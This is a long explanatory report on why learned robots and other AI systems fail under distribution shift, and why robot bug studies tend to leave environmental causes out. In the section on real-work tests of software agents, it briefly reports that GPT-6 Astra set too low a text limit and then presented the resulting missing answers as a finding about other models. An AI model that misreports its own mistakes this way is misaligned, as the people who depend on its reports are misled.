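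0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.96

In a hospital waiting area only half of the people step aside, and the same glance gives

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

A robot trained in the office has an expected error rate of 4% for people who look at it, but in the waiting area it will misjudge 27% of them. Engineers who know the new proportions can correct the prediction with the same arithmetic, without retraining the robot.

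In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, and not only because some categories have become more common. For example, when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and a person stands 1 metre ahead, it can safely keep going for a moment on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it needs 1.36 metres to stop and should already be braking. The robot has no sensor for the floor, so its readings are identical in both cases, and software that checks for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the change.

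If the maker adds a moisture sensor, the same mop causes a covariate shift instead. Wet readings rarely or never occurred in training, but the correct response to them doesn't change. The kind of shift therefore depends on what the system measures as well as on what happens in the corridor. This affects the remedy. Training on more examples of wet floors will help a robot that can tell them from dry ones, but a robot that can't will only become more cautious everywhere.

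### Shortcuts and underspecification

Some learned systems fail after a change that looks irrelevant to the task because they were relying on a feature that is itself irrelevant. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not everywhere the system will have to work.

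*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a medical example. Winkler and colleagues had found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good clue in the training images, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse on the standard test. But a network that helps doctors with diagnosis has to judge lesions that nobody has marked yet. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because relying on the ink raises the test score, so any network that does well on the test should have the same flaw.

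Sometimes a test doesn't reward the wrong behaviour but can't rule it out either. This happens when a training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about

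β − 1/D

per day. Early case counts reveal only this difference, not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Either way the infections double about every three and a half days, and no test on early data can tell the two apart. But the standard formula for the peak of such an epidemic, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, has 30% of the population infected at once if D is 10 and under 5% if D is 2. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the early data identically and predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

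Models trained on real data can also perform equally well in familiar conditions but differently in new ones, a sign of underspecification. Researchers built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts pressure in the eye from a person's genes, changing only which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each version used. All did about equally well on British people, the group used for training, but their results varied far more on a group of non-British people. The correlation between a version's rank in one group and its rank in the other was only 0.135, so choosing the version with the best British score would have been little better than choosing at random. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, changing only the random numbers used, and the copies' accuracy on ordinary test images stayed within a fraction of a point of 75.9%. They then gave such sets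 of near-identical models harder tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found signs of underspecification in every field.

Two copies of the robot's braking network could differ in this way. One might use only the distance to the person. The other might also use how sharply the robot slowed at its previous stop, which varied a little in the records as the wheels wore down. The two would score nearly the same on dry floors, but on a mopped floor the second copy would start braking earlier after one long skid. If the maker has both copies and knows to test them on a wet floor, it can pick the better one. With a structural failure, the maker can't solve the problem by picking another copy, because every copy has the flaw until somebody changes the data.

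### Robot arms with the camera moved

The most detailed evidence about robots comes from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce a robot's movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. By 2025 several models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was less impressive than it looked, because the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that were too small to see.

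*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models by changing one condition at a time. The changes were to the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the textures of walls and tables, the image quality, or the arrangement of objects. The table shows the success rates of three models that performed almost equally before the changes, and the average loss across all ten.

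| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 30 points |
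| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 23 points |

Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, about as much as an accidental bump might. But they also moved it to as much as twice its original distance and swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. Few engineers would expect an arm to work after changes that large without recalibration.

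Moving the camera hurts performance more than changing the lighting because it changes how places in the image correspond to places on the table. A cup that appears at the same place in the image then requires a different arm movement, whereas a change in lighting leaves the correct movement the same. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why changes of viewpoint and starting pose are so hard to handle. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved. The wrist camera also partly explains why models tolerate changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

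Rewriting the instructions caused only a small loss, which made the models look robust to new wording, but they were making little use of the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate fell significantly only on the longest tasks. They then asked models for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup anyway. If a scene in training always comes with the same task, a model can learn what to do from the picture without relying on the words. This is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues.

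Zhou and colleagues found similar failures when they tested OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5. A model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket still did so when the instruction was a string of random letters. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. A model that could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when told to do both in one instruction.

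Success rates fell from above 90% to zero in several of these tests, most consistently when objects moved or the task changed. The exception was π0.5, which, after the objects had moved, still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks where the other two models scored zero. It also tolerated displacements about twice as large as the other two could before it failed completely.

Conditions often change in more than one way at once, so Fei and colleagues also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with pairs of changes. If two changes acted independently, a model that keeps 80% of its success after one and 70% after the other would keep 56% (80% of 70%) after both. The actual results were consistently lower than this calculation predicts. A maker who tests a robot separately in dim light and with a shifted camera will therefore tend to overestimate how well it handles both at once.

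### What changed in 2026

Later models do much better on some of these tests. The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. Under the official rule, as described in *DIVA* (2026), a model may train on the standard LIBERO demonstrations but not on altered ones. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% overall, compared with about 70% for the best of the ten models in the original study.

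Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions. The table compares its success rates on four of the seven changes with those of two newer methods, one from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* and one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT before extra training | After extra training | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
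|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |

The extra demonstrations nearly solved the camera problem but helped little with changes in starting pose. The overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and camera changes account for about half of that gain. *ΔWAM* shows the opposite pattern, nearly solving changes in starting pose but remaining weak on camera changes. However, its reported total of 87.8% seems inconsistent with its separate scores. If those scores are weighted by the number of tasks *DIVA* lists for each change, even a perfect score on image noise would bring the total to only 83%.

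No method in the table is best at everything, and a method can handle most changes well and still fail badly on one. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, changes in lighting, backgrounds and image noise each lowered the model's score by less than 2 points, but moving the camera lowered it from 88.6% to 9.8%.

In November 2026, a wider test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran seven models through 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, 93,800 attempts in all. The disturbances affected the camera images, the instructions, the arm's readings of its own position, its motor commands and the objects in the scene. Success rates fell from 79% to 97% in undisturbed conditions to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, reducing success rates to an average of 33% of their undisturbed level. The figure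 was 39% for errors in the measured position of the gripper, 48% for a delay between command and movement, and 78% for extra objects on the table, which did the least harm.

Individual models differed widely around these averages. Under motion blur, one model kept 2% of its normal success rate and another kept 69%. When distracting text was added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, kept almost none of theirs, even at the mildest strength, while the other five kept roughly 60% or more. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both succeeded in exactly 95% of undisturbed attempts, but their success rates differed by 7.7 percentage points under disturbance. This resembles underspecification, but the comparison is looser than D'Amour and colleagues' because the two models differ in design and training, not only in their random numbers.

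How much these figures should worry a robot buyer depends on how often each disturbance occurs in the buyer's workplace. Chen and colleagues weight all disturbances equally, but no real workplace has them in equal proportions. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed attempts and 62.7% of disturbed ones. If one attempt in ten were disturbed, with the same mix of disturbances, it would succeed in 93.6% of attempts overall, and the gap between AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 would shrink to less than a point. But a lasting disturbance, such as a camera knocked out of place, would affect every attempt.

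Scores also depend heavily on which disturbances are tested. The model π0.5 scored about 85% on LIBERO-Plus, 63% on LIBERO-MOR and 38% on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. Some of the spread may come from different versions of the model and different test software. Even without disturbances, for example, UniVLA succeeded in 95% of attempts in the tests by Fei and colleagues and 79% in those by Chen and colleagues.

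### Unfamiliar homes

Success in a simulator is weak evidence that a robot will work in a real kitchen. Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in real homes that were absent from the training data, and had wheeled robots with two arms do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom. *π0.5* (2025) describes training the model on about 400 hours of data from such robots, together with a much larger amount from other robots and from the web. Performance in new homes rose as the researchers increased the number of places in the training data, and with about 100 places the model did roughly as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test homes.

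This is good evidence that a learned robot can work in surroundings its makers never recorded, and it is consistent with π0.5's better results in the simulated tests, but it has limits. The company tested its own product in a small number of homes, and its researchers report recurring trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and spills that the robot's own arm hid from its camera. Failing at a chore also does little harm. A robot that leaves one plate on the table has still done most of its job, but a delivery robot has to stop in time for everyone, not just most people.

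### From simulation to the real world

Recording thousands of hours of real robots is slow, so many engineers train networks in simulation, where a robot can practise continuously without damaging hardware. Simulators compute friction, contact and camera images with simplified formulas, and a network can come to depend on those simplifications. It then performs worse on a real machine, a loss that engineers call the simulation gap. Engineers know about this distribution shift in advance because they create it by training in simulation.

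One remedy is to vary the simulation so much that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. Although these images looked nothing like photographs, the network located objects in real camera images to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them up.

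*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) extended randomisation to physical properties. The researchers trained a network entirely in simulation, automatically widening the ranges of friction, cube size and other properties as the network improved. The network could then control a real hand, but it solved the cube in only 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions and 60% from easier ones, which is too unreliable for factory use. The hand kept working, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, conditions the simulation had never included.

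Suppose the delivery robot's maker trains its braking network in a simulated corridor where friction varies at random between 0.1 and 0.8. At 0.1 the robot needs 2.04 metres to stop, five times as far as on the dry office floor. A network without any information about grip has to use one braking distance for all floors. If training penalises every collision severely, the network will learn to brake 2 metres away from everyone, and the robot will often stop for people who were about to step aside. A network with some memory can do better by estimating grip from how quickly the robot slowed at earlier stops, but that estimate can't account for a wet patch the robot hasn't reached.

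The range of friction values used in training is also an assumption about the floors the robot will meet. Cooking oil might lower friction to 0.05, where the robot needs more than 4 metres to stop, and the network never trained on friction that low. But the range is recorded in a settings file, so an engineer can compare it with measurements of real floors. Assumptions about properties that nobody thought to vary remain hidden.

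### Hospitals and office work

Similar problems had appeared in medicine before these robot tests. Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic and the researchers defined the onset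 of sepsis differently, which may explain some of the difference in results, so it may not all be due to Michigan's patients being unusual.

The hospital had already seen a plainer case of shift in April 2020, when it switched the model off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found what looks like a shortcut. Epic's model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come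 from signs, similar to the ink around the skin lesions, that doctors already suspected the illness.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, matched specialists on existing photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for their paper *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many clinics had no dark room for taking the photographs, and the system rejected 21% of about 1,800 images as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, sometimes at another hospital, and slow internet connections held up the queue for everyone else. The problem was delay rather than wrong diagnoses. Rejecting poor images was the cautious choice, but the clinics still didn't get the quick screening they wanted.

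A larger trial in Thailand went better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study that followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists who checked the images detected 85%. The poor start showed that the network's accuracy on good photographs had been the wrong thing to rely on, but the network could still be useful in Thai clinics.

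Software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, also do worse at real work than in tests. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In an earlier round, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts such work as failed because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. It also points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for them. In one real task, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on text for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented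 this as a finding about the models. An index can also hide different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software. The first round of real work had only 11 tasks, however (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Will broader data close the gap?

Optimists argue that learned systems fail in new conditions mostly because their training data lacks variety, and that makers will fix this as fleets of robots send back more recordings. They can point to recent progress. In 2025, ten robot models lost an average of 60 points when the arm started in a different pose. A year later, two newer methods succeeded in 66% and 96% of such attempts. Performance in unfamiliar homes also rose with the number of places in the training data.

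Varied training has helped less evenly than this suggests. Fei and colleagues cite π0 as an example of the benefits of diverse training, yet it succeeded in only 6.6% of attempts from a new starting pose. Their extra demonstrations helped greatly when the camera changed, but the same automated process produced both the demonstrations and the altered tasks. This shows that a network can learn to handle changes its engineers have listed. The home tests of π0.5 are better evidence about conditions nobody listed, which are harder to handle.

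Pessimists reply that rare conditions never run out. A log of past conditions can be used to estimate how often new ones will appear. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) develops Alan Turing's idea that the probability of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the delivery company sorts 10,000 stops by condition and finds 30 conditions that occurred only once. Then about 0.3% of future stops will involve a new condition. If a log of 100,000 stops contains 100 such conditions, the share falls to 0.1%. Ten times the data has cut the rate of new conditions by two thirds, and if the pattern continues, cutting it by another two thirds will take a million stops in total.

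Chen and colleagues tested 22 disturbances at three strengths each, but applied only one at a time. Disturbances can also occur together, and counting the different strengths, these 22 can form 2,079 pairs. The formula, like any estimate from logged data, also fails if conditions change.

Still, a new condition does not always cause a failure. People meet new conditions daily and mostly manage, and π0.5 put away dishes in kitchens it had never seen. The risk depends on how often the remaining surprises occur, how often the system fails in them and how bad the failures are. Surprises in 0.1% of tasks may already be few enough for a robot that tidies bedrooms, but that rate may be too high for a car that passes thousands of people a day.

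But more recordings don't help with a condition that the sensors can't detect. The delivery robot's maker could add a million stops to the training data, half of them on wet floors, and the network would still receive the same readings on wet and dry floors until the wheels began to slide. A moisture sensor or a message from the cleaner would help more.

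## Why do studies of robot bugs leave the environment out, and should they?

Anyone who plans to run delivery robots on floors that people mop would like to know how many robot failures are caused by conditions such as a wet floor. That number is hard to find, even though researchers have questioned robot developers and examined more than 2,000 bugs in robot software. Most of these studies leave the environment out, one by an explicit rule and the others because of how researchers collect and sort their cases.

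### What developers reported

The explicit rule comes from *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017), a survey at Bielefeld University in Germany. Wienke and Wrede sent an online questionnaire to robotics mailing lists in January 2015 and received 61 complete answers, 86% of them from university researchers and doctoral candidates and only 7% from people in industry. Respondents rated how often each of ten causes had led to the failures they knew of, on a scale from "never" to "very often". Hardware ranked as the most frequent cause, followed by configuration, coordination, deployment, communication between programs, and logic errors.

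The questionnaire's ten options did not include the environment, which Wienke and Wrede left out because it "does not represent a real defect in any component of the system". A respondent thinking of something like the wet floor could have chosen "specification error", but the questionnaire's example of one was a component that receives inputs other than those specified, which suggests a problem inside the machine.

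The next question asked what other causes people had seen, and respondents typed in their own. Wienke and Wrede split the answers into 20 separate items, seven of which fitted causes already on the list. Of the remaining 13, they assigned three to drivers and operating systems, one to limits of the hardware, one to colleagues who changed the robot's configuration, and eight to the environment. Slightly shortened, the eight are:

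- noise in the environment, such as changing light or sound
- changed maps or environments
- in field robotics, the environment as "the first enemy"
- environment changes
- unprofessional users
- wrong usage
- limitations of algorithms
- limitations of perception

So the cause people most often added was the one the survey had excluded. How much this means depends on what counts as environment. Light, maps and outdoor terrain clearly do. Unprofessional users and wrong usage also count under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, which includes people in a system's environment. But limits of algorithms and of perception are properties of the robot, and they cause failures only when someone uses the robot where those limits matter. Wienke and Wrede were not quite consistent here, since they filed "sensor limitations" under hardware and "perception limitations" under environment. They also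 filed unreliable Wi-Fi under hardware, although walls and other people's networks can cause it. The count could range from four on a strict reading to ten on a generous one.

At most 8 of the 61 respondents (13%) mentioned the environment, and fewer if one person typed several of the items. That is a small share, but open questions normally yield far fewer mentions of any one item than a list that everyone rates, because people answer only with what they think of and bother to type. So the survey can't show how the environment would have scored against hardware. Wienke and Wrede concluded that the answers show how important the gap is between the intended use of robots and what they can do in their real surroundings.

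The only earlier systematic study of robot faults they knew of, by Steinbauer, did include the environment. Steinbauer surveyed 17 teams from RoboCup, an international competition best known for robot football. The survey's taxonomy had a separate class for faults in a robot's interaction with its environment, people and other robots. Yet as a cause of faults in the robots' platforms, "environmental conditions" scored only 0.47 out of 5, and algorithms scored far higher.

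This is limited evidence against the idea that the environment is a major cause. Football robots play on a pitch whose size and markings are set by the rules, so their designers know more about the surroundings than the designers of a delivery robot do. The score also concerns the platform, the physical machine. Unusual lighting doesn't damage a wheel, but it may well stop the software from finding the ball, and a team could reasonably report that as a problem with an algorithm.

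### How bugs get into a collection

Most later researchers have counted bugs in public code instead of asking developers. Open-source projects keep lists of reported problems (issues) and proposed code changes (pull requests). Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe such studies as giving a bird's-eye view of a system's potential problems without running it. The selection criteria in these studies already remove most failures like the wet-floor collision, so the researchers don't need a separate rule to exclude the environment.

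Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, come closest to including the environment. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used open-source framework for building robots out of reusable programs. They collected the 1,402 issues and pull requests that developers of ten ROS projects had closed and labelled as bugs. They searched these for bugs in the interaction between programs, between software and hardware, or between the robot and its surroundings. They dropped any bug that had an unclear description or no code change to fix it. This left 364 bugs, and they studied a random third of them, 121.

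Twenty of the 121 bugs, or about 17%, were environmental, but in most of these the surroundings were ordinary and the code that dealt with them was wrong. Nine involved collision detection, four planning, and three the processing of sensor data. In one of the collision detection bugs, the software had left an object's shape out of the scene it used for planning, so the robot could drive into the object. Only three of the 121 bugs, or 2.5%, came from conditions the developers had not expected, and they fixed all three by adding code for the unusual case. One of these bugs made a robot's planning program crash when several moving obstacles came close, because a function that draws a line to clear obstacles from the map had received a line whose two ends were the same point.

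Researchers who study self-driving software tend to sort bugs by the programmer's mistake. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 commits (recorded changes to code) and 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Its 13 root causes include flawed algorithms, wrong numerical values, missing conditions and misuse of memory, but not the environment. If a car has no rule for some situation on the road, the bug will probably be classified as a missing condition.

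Later researchers reused this list. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) applied it to the same two systems and added two causes, spelling and syntax errors and dependencies on other software. They searched 15,099 merged pull requests (changes the projects had accepted) for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault", and kept only the 1,331 fixes that changed a single file. Zampetti (2022) also built on Garcia and colleagues' list to classify bugs in machines that software controls. A cause missing from the 2020 list can therefore be missing from later studies without anyone having decided again to leave it out.

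Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, studied robots controlled by an AI model. From 80 projects they collected reports that had a bug label and a response from a developer, then removed any that nobody could reproduce or that only asked for improvements. They sorted the remaining 885 bugs into 18 causes. The environment is not one of these causes, and ten of them closely resemble causes on Garcia and colleagues' list.

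Their results also show that sorting bugs by their cause in the code can hide the role of the physical world. Liao and colleagues first grouped the 885 bugs by what the robot software failed to do. The largest named group, with 168 bugs, was incomplete modelling of physical features such as fluids and soft objects. When they grouped the same bugs by cause in the code, those 168 were mostly classed as errors such as wrong assignments, missing checks and misused interfaces. These are mainly bugs in simulators, not failures on real floors, but sorting by cause in the code would hide the role of a real floor in the same way.

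Some collections include only bugs that a computer can replay. In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the faulty software for each of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems so that other researchers can run it. In *Robo-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) also required the developers' own tests to fail before the fix and pass after it, in repeated runs without network access. They discarded tests whose results varied between runs. They started with 61,655 merged pull requests, found 1,567 candidates with both a problem report and tests, and ended up with 236 bugs. Many candidates dropped out for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of disk space. But a collision that follows only 4% of stops on wet floors would vary between runs, and the tests run in a software container, without a physical floor.

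All these rules are sensible for their purpose, but they bias the share of failures that researchers attribute to the environment. Suppose that robots fail 100 times, 60 times because of coding mistakes and 40 times because of conditions nobody planned for. The developers patch 54 of the 60 coding mistakes but only 10 of the other 40 failures, because in most of those cases the users dry the floor, move the robot or stop using it. A researcher who collects patches will find 64 bugs, 10 of them environmental, and report a share of 16% when the true share is 40%. These numbers are invented, and researchers would overstate the environmental share if developers patched environmental failures more readily than coding mistakes. None of the studies measures how often developers patch each kind of failure.

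### Records that start from the failure

Some studies count every failure, whatever its cause, and classify the causes afterward. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of ground robots used in search and rescue and in the military. It classifies each failure by whether its cause was physical or human, how much it affected the robot, and whether it could be repaired. The robots ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes included unstable control systems, limited wireless range, and platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions. The study counts a robot stuck in rubble that its tracks were not made for as a failure, whether or not a patch could have fixed the problem.

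The largest public record of this sort covers self-driving cars in California. The state requires companies that test these cars with a driver on board to report every disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves automated mode. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, the official definition covers both detected failures of the technology and situations in which the driver must take over immediately for safety. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) notes that either the system or the driver can initiate a disengagement. A driver can therefore take over because a flooded road looks dangerous without first deciding whether the car is defective.

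Companies have filed more than 160,000 such records since 2014, each with the time, place and a description of the event, according to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025). Researchers have used them to study what leads to disengagements. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), which applies the idea to remotely driven cars, lists the usual subjects of this research as how often disengagements happen, the technical failures behind them, and the operating conditions that contribute to them. With the last two, researchers could, at least in principle, count the same failure under both its surroundings and its technical cause.

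The Californian records have their own weaknesses. Critics told VentureBeat that the definition of a disengagement leaves companies room to withhold certain events. A disengagement is also not always a failure, because a cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which draws on the reports for 2020 to 2023, gives Waymo 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles in 2020, or one in about 30,000 miles. That rate is useful for judging progress, but it doesn't show whether the disengagements came from rain, software crashes or something else.

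### Why the shares don't add up to an answer

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | What it counts | What gets a case in | Where the environment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienke and Wrede | ratings and comments from 61 developers | a developer remembers it | 8 of 13 causes that respondents added |
| Steinbauer | ratings from 17 RoboCup teams | a team remembers it | 0.47 out of 5 for platform faults |
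| Chen and colleagues, ROS software | 121 interaction bugs | closed, labelled as a bug, has a patch | 20 bugs, 3 of them from unexpected conditions |
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 driving-software bugs | found in two projects' code histories | not among 13 causes |
| Chen and colleagues, driving software | 1,331 fixes | merged, changes one file | not among 15 causes |
| Liao and colleagues | 885 bugs in AI-controlled robots | bug label, developer response, reproducible | not among 18 causes |
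| Californian reports | disengagements | car or driver ends automated mode | in the companies' descriptions |

Averaging the fourth column or picking out a typical value would be a mistake, because the figures measure different things. The score of 0.47 out of 5 is a rating, not a share. The 17% from the ROS study is a share of interaction bugs, a group that Chen and colleagues had already selected by searching for words such as "hardware" and "behaviour". The group's share of all bugs is unknown. The share of all failures that these bugs cause is also unknown, because one bug can cause thousands of failures and another none.

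The studies also cover very different machines. Wienke and Wrede warn that their results apply to research systems, not industrial products. A laboratory robot usually works near the people who built it, who know what it can't do. The ROS projects are components that other people assemble into robots. If a company's robot slides on a wet floor, the company has little reason to tell the volunteers who maintain a path-planning program, and they could fairly reply that tyres are outside the program's scope.

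Counting each case under a single cause adds to the difficulty. Chen and colleagues put every interaction bug into exactly one category. But several things contributed to the crash in Tempe, including the software's assumption about where people cross and an inattentive employee. Two researchers who agreed on all the facts could choose different causes for the crash, and the environment's share of cases would depend on that choice.

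So the published figures support neither the claim that unplanned conditions cause few robot failures nor the claim that they cause most of them.

### The case for leaving the environment out

Studies of bugs that aim to help people repair code have good reason to include only bugs that a code change can fix. If a planning program crashes when a line's two endpoints are identical, a programmer can find the faulty function, assign the job to whoever maintains it, reproduce the crash and release a patch. A report that the floor was wet doesn't give the programmer any code to change.

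This reason is stronger now that AI models also repair code. Haratian and colleagues gave their 236 bugs to several coding agents, which are AI models that can edit and run software. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, fixed 56.5% of them, and the weakest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fixed 43.9%. They could measure this only because each bug comes with tests that a correct repair has to pass. To grade an agent this way on a complaint that the robot does badly in rain, someone would first have to turn the complaint into a test.

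A category for the environment could also absorb most of the others, because what activates a dormant fault often comes from outside the system. The Patriot's clock error grew large enough to matter only because the crew left the battery running for many hours without a restart, and the unprotected conversion in Ariane 5's software failed only when the software flew on a faster rocket. If whatever activates a fault counts as its cause, many coding mistakes become environmental, and the category no longer helps distinguish one kind of fault from another.

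Wienke and Wrede's list of answers suggests another argument for leaving the environment out, though they do not make it themselves. Developers who blame the environment may stop looking for other causes. "Wrong usage" and "unprofessional users" may be accurate descriptions, or they may come from a developer who built a confusing interface. If a survey does not allow the environment as an answer, developers have to consider what in the robot allowed the failure.

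### The case against

That last argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because if something in the robot allowed the failure, the environment was not the whole cause and the failure should not have been excluded. Avižienis and colleagues also take this view, holding that an external fault does harm only through an internal one, such as an unwarranted assumption. Wienke and Wrede exclude these failures on the grounds that no component has a real defect. That may be true of every component in the delivery robot, but the reasoning assumes that a flaw must be in a component. The assumption about grip connects the speed, the braking distance and the floor, so an engineer who checks the sensor, the brakes and the software one at a time will not find it.

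The survey's answers support this. Wienke and Wrede also asked for descriptions of typical bugs and received 21, two of which they marked as related to the environment. In one, noisy data made a robot switch endlessly between two states. The developers recorded the data, looked for the unexpected situation and modified the system to handle it correctly. In the other, a robot grasped an object but registered the grasp as failed, then started again or gave up. The respondent mentioned sensor trouble and noise as possible causes, but wrote that the root cause is often a case that the system doesn't handle correctly. Wienke and Wrede classified both bugs under coordination as well as environment. The exclusion in their rating question would have been hard to apply to either.

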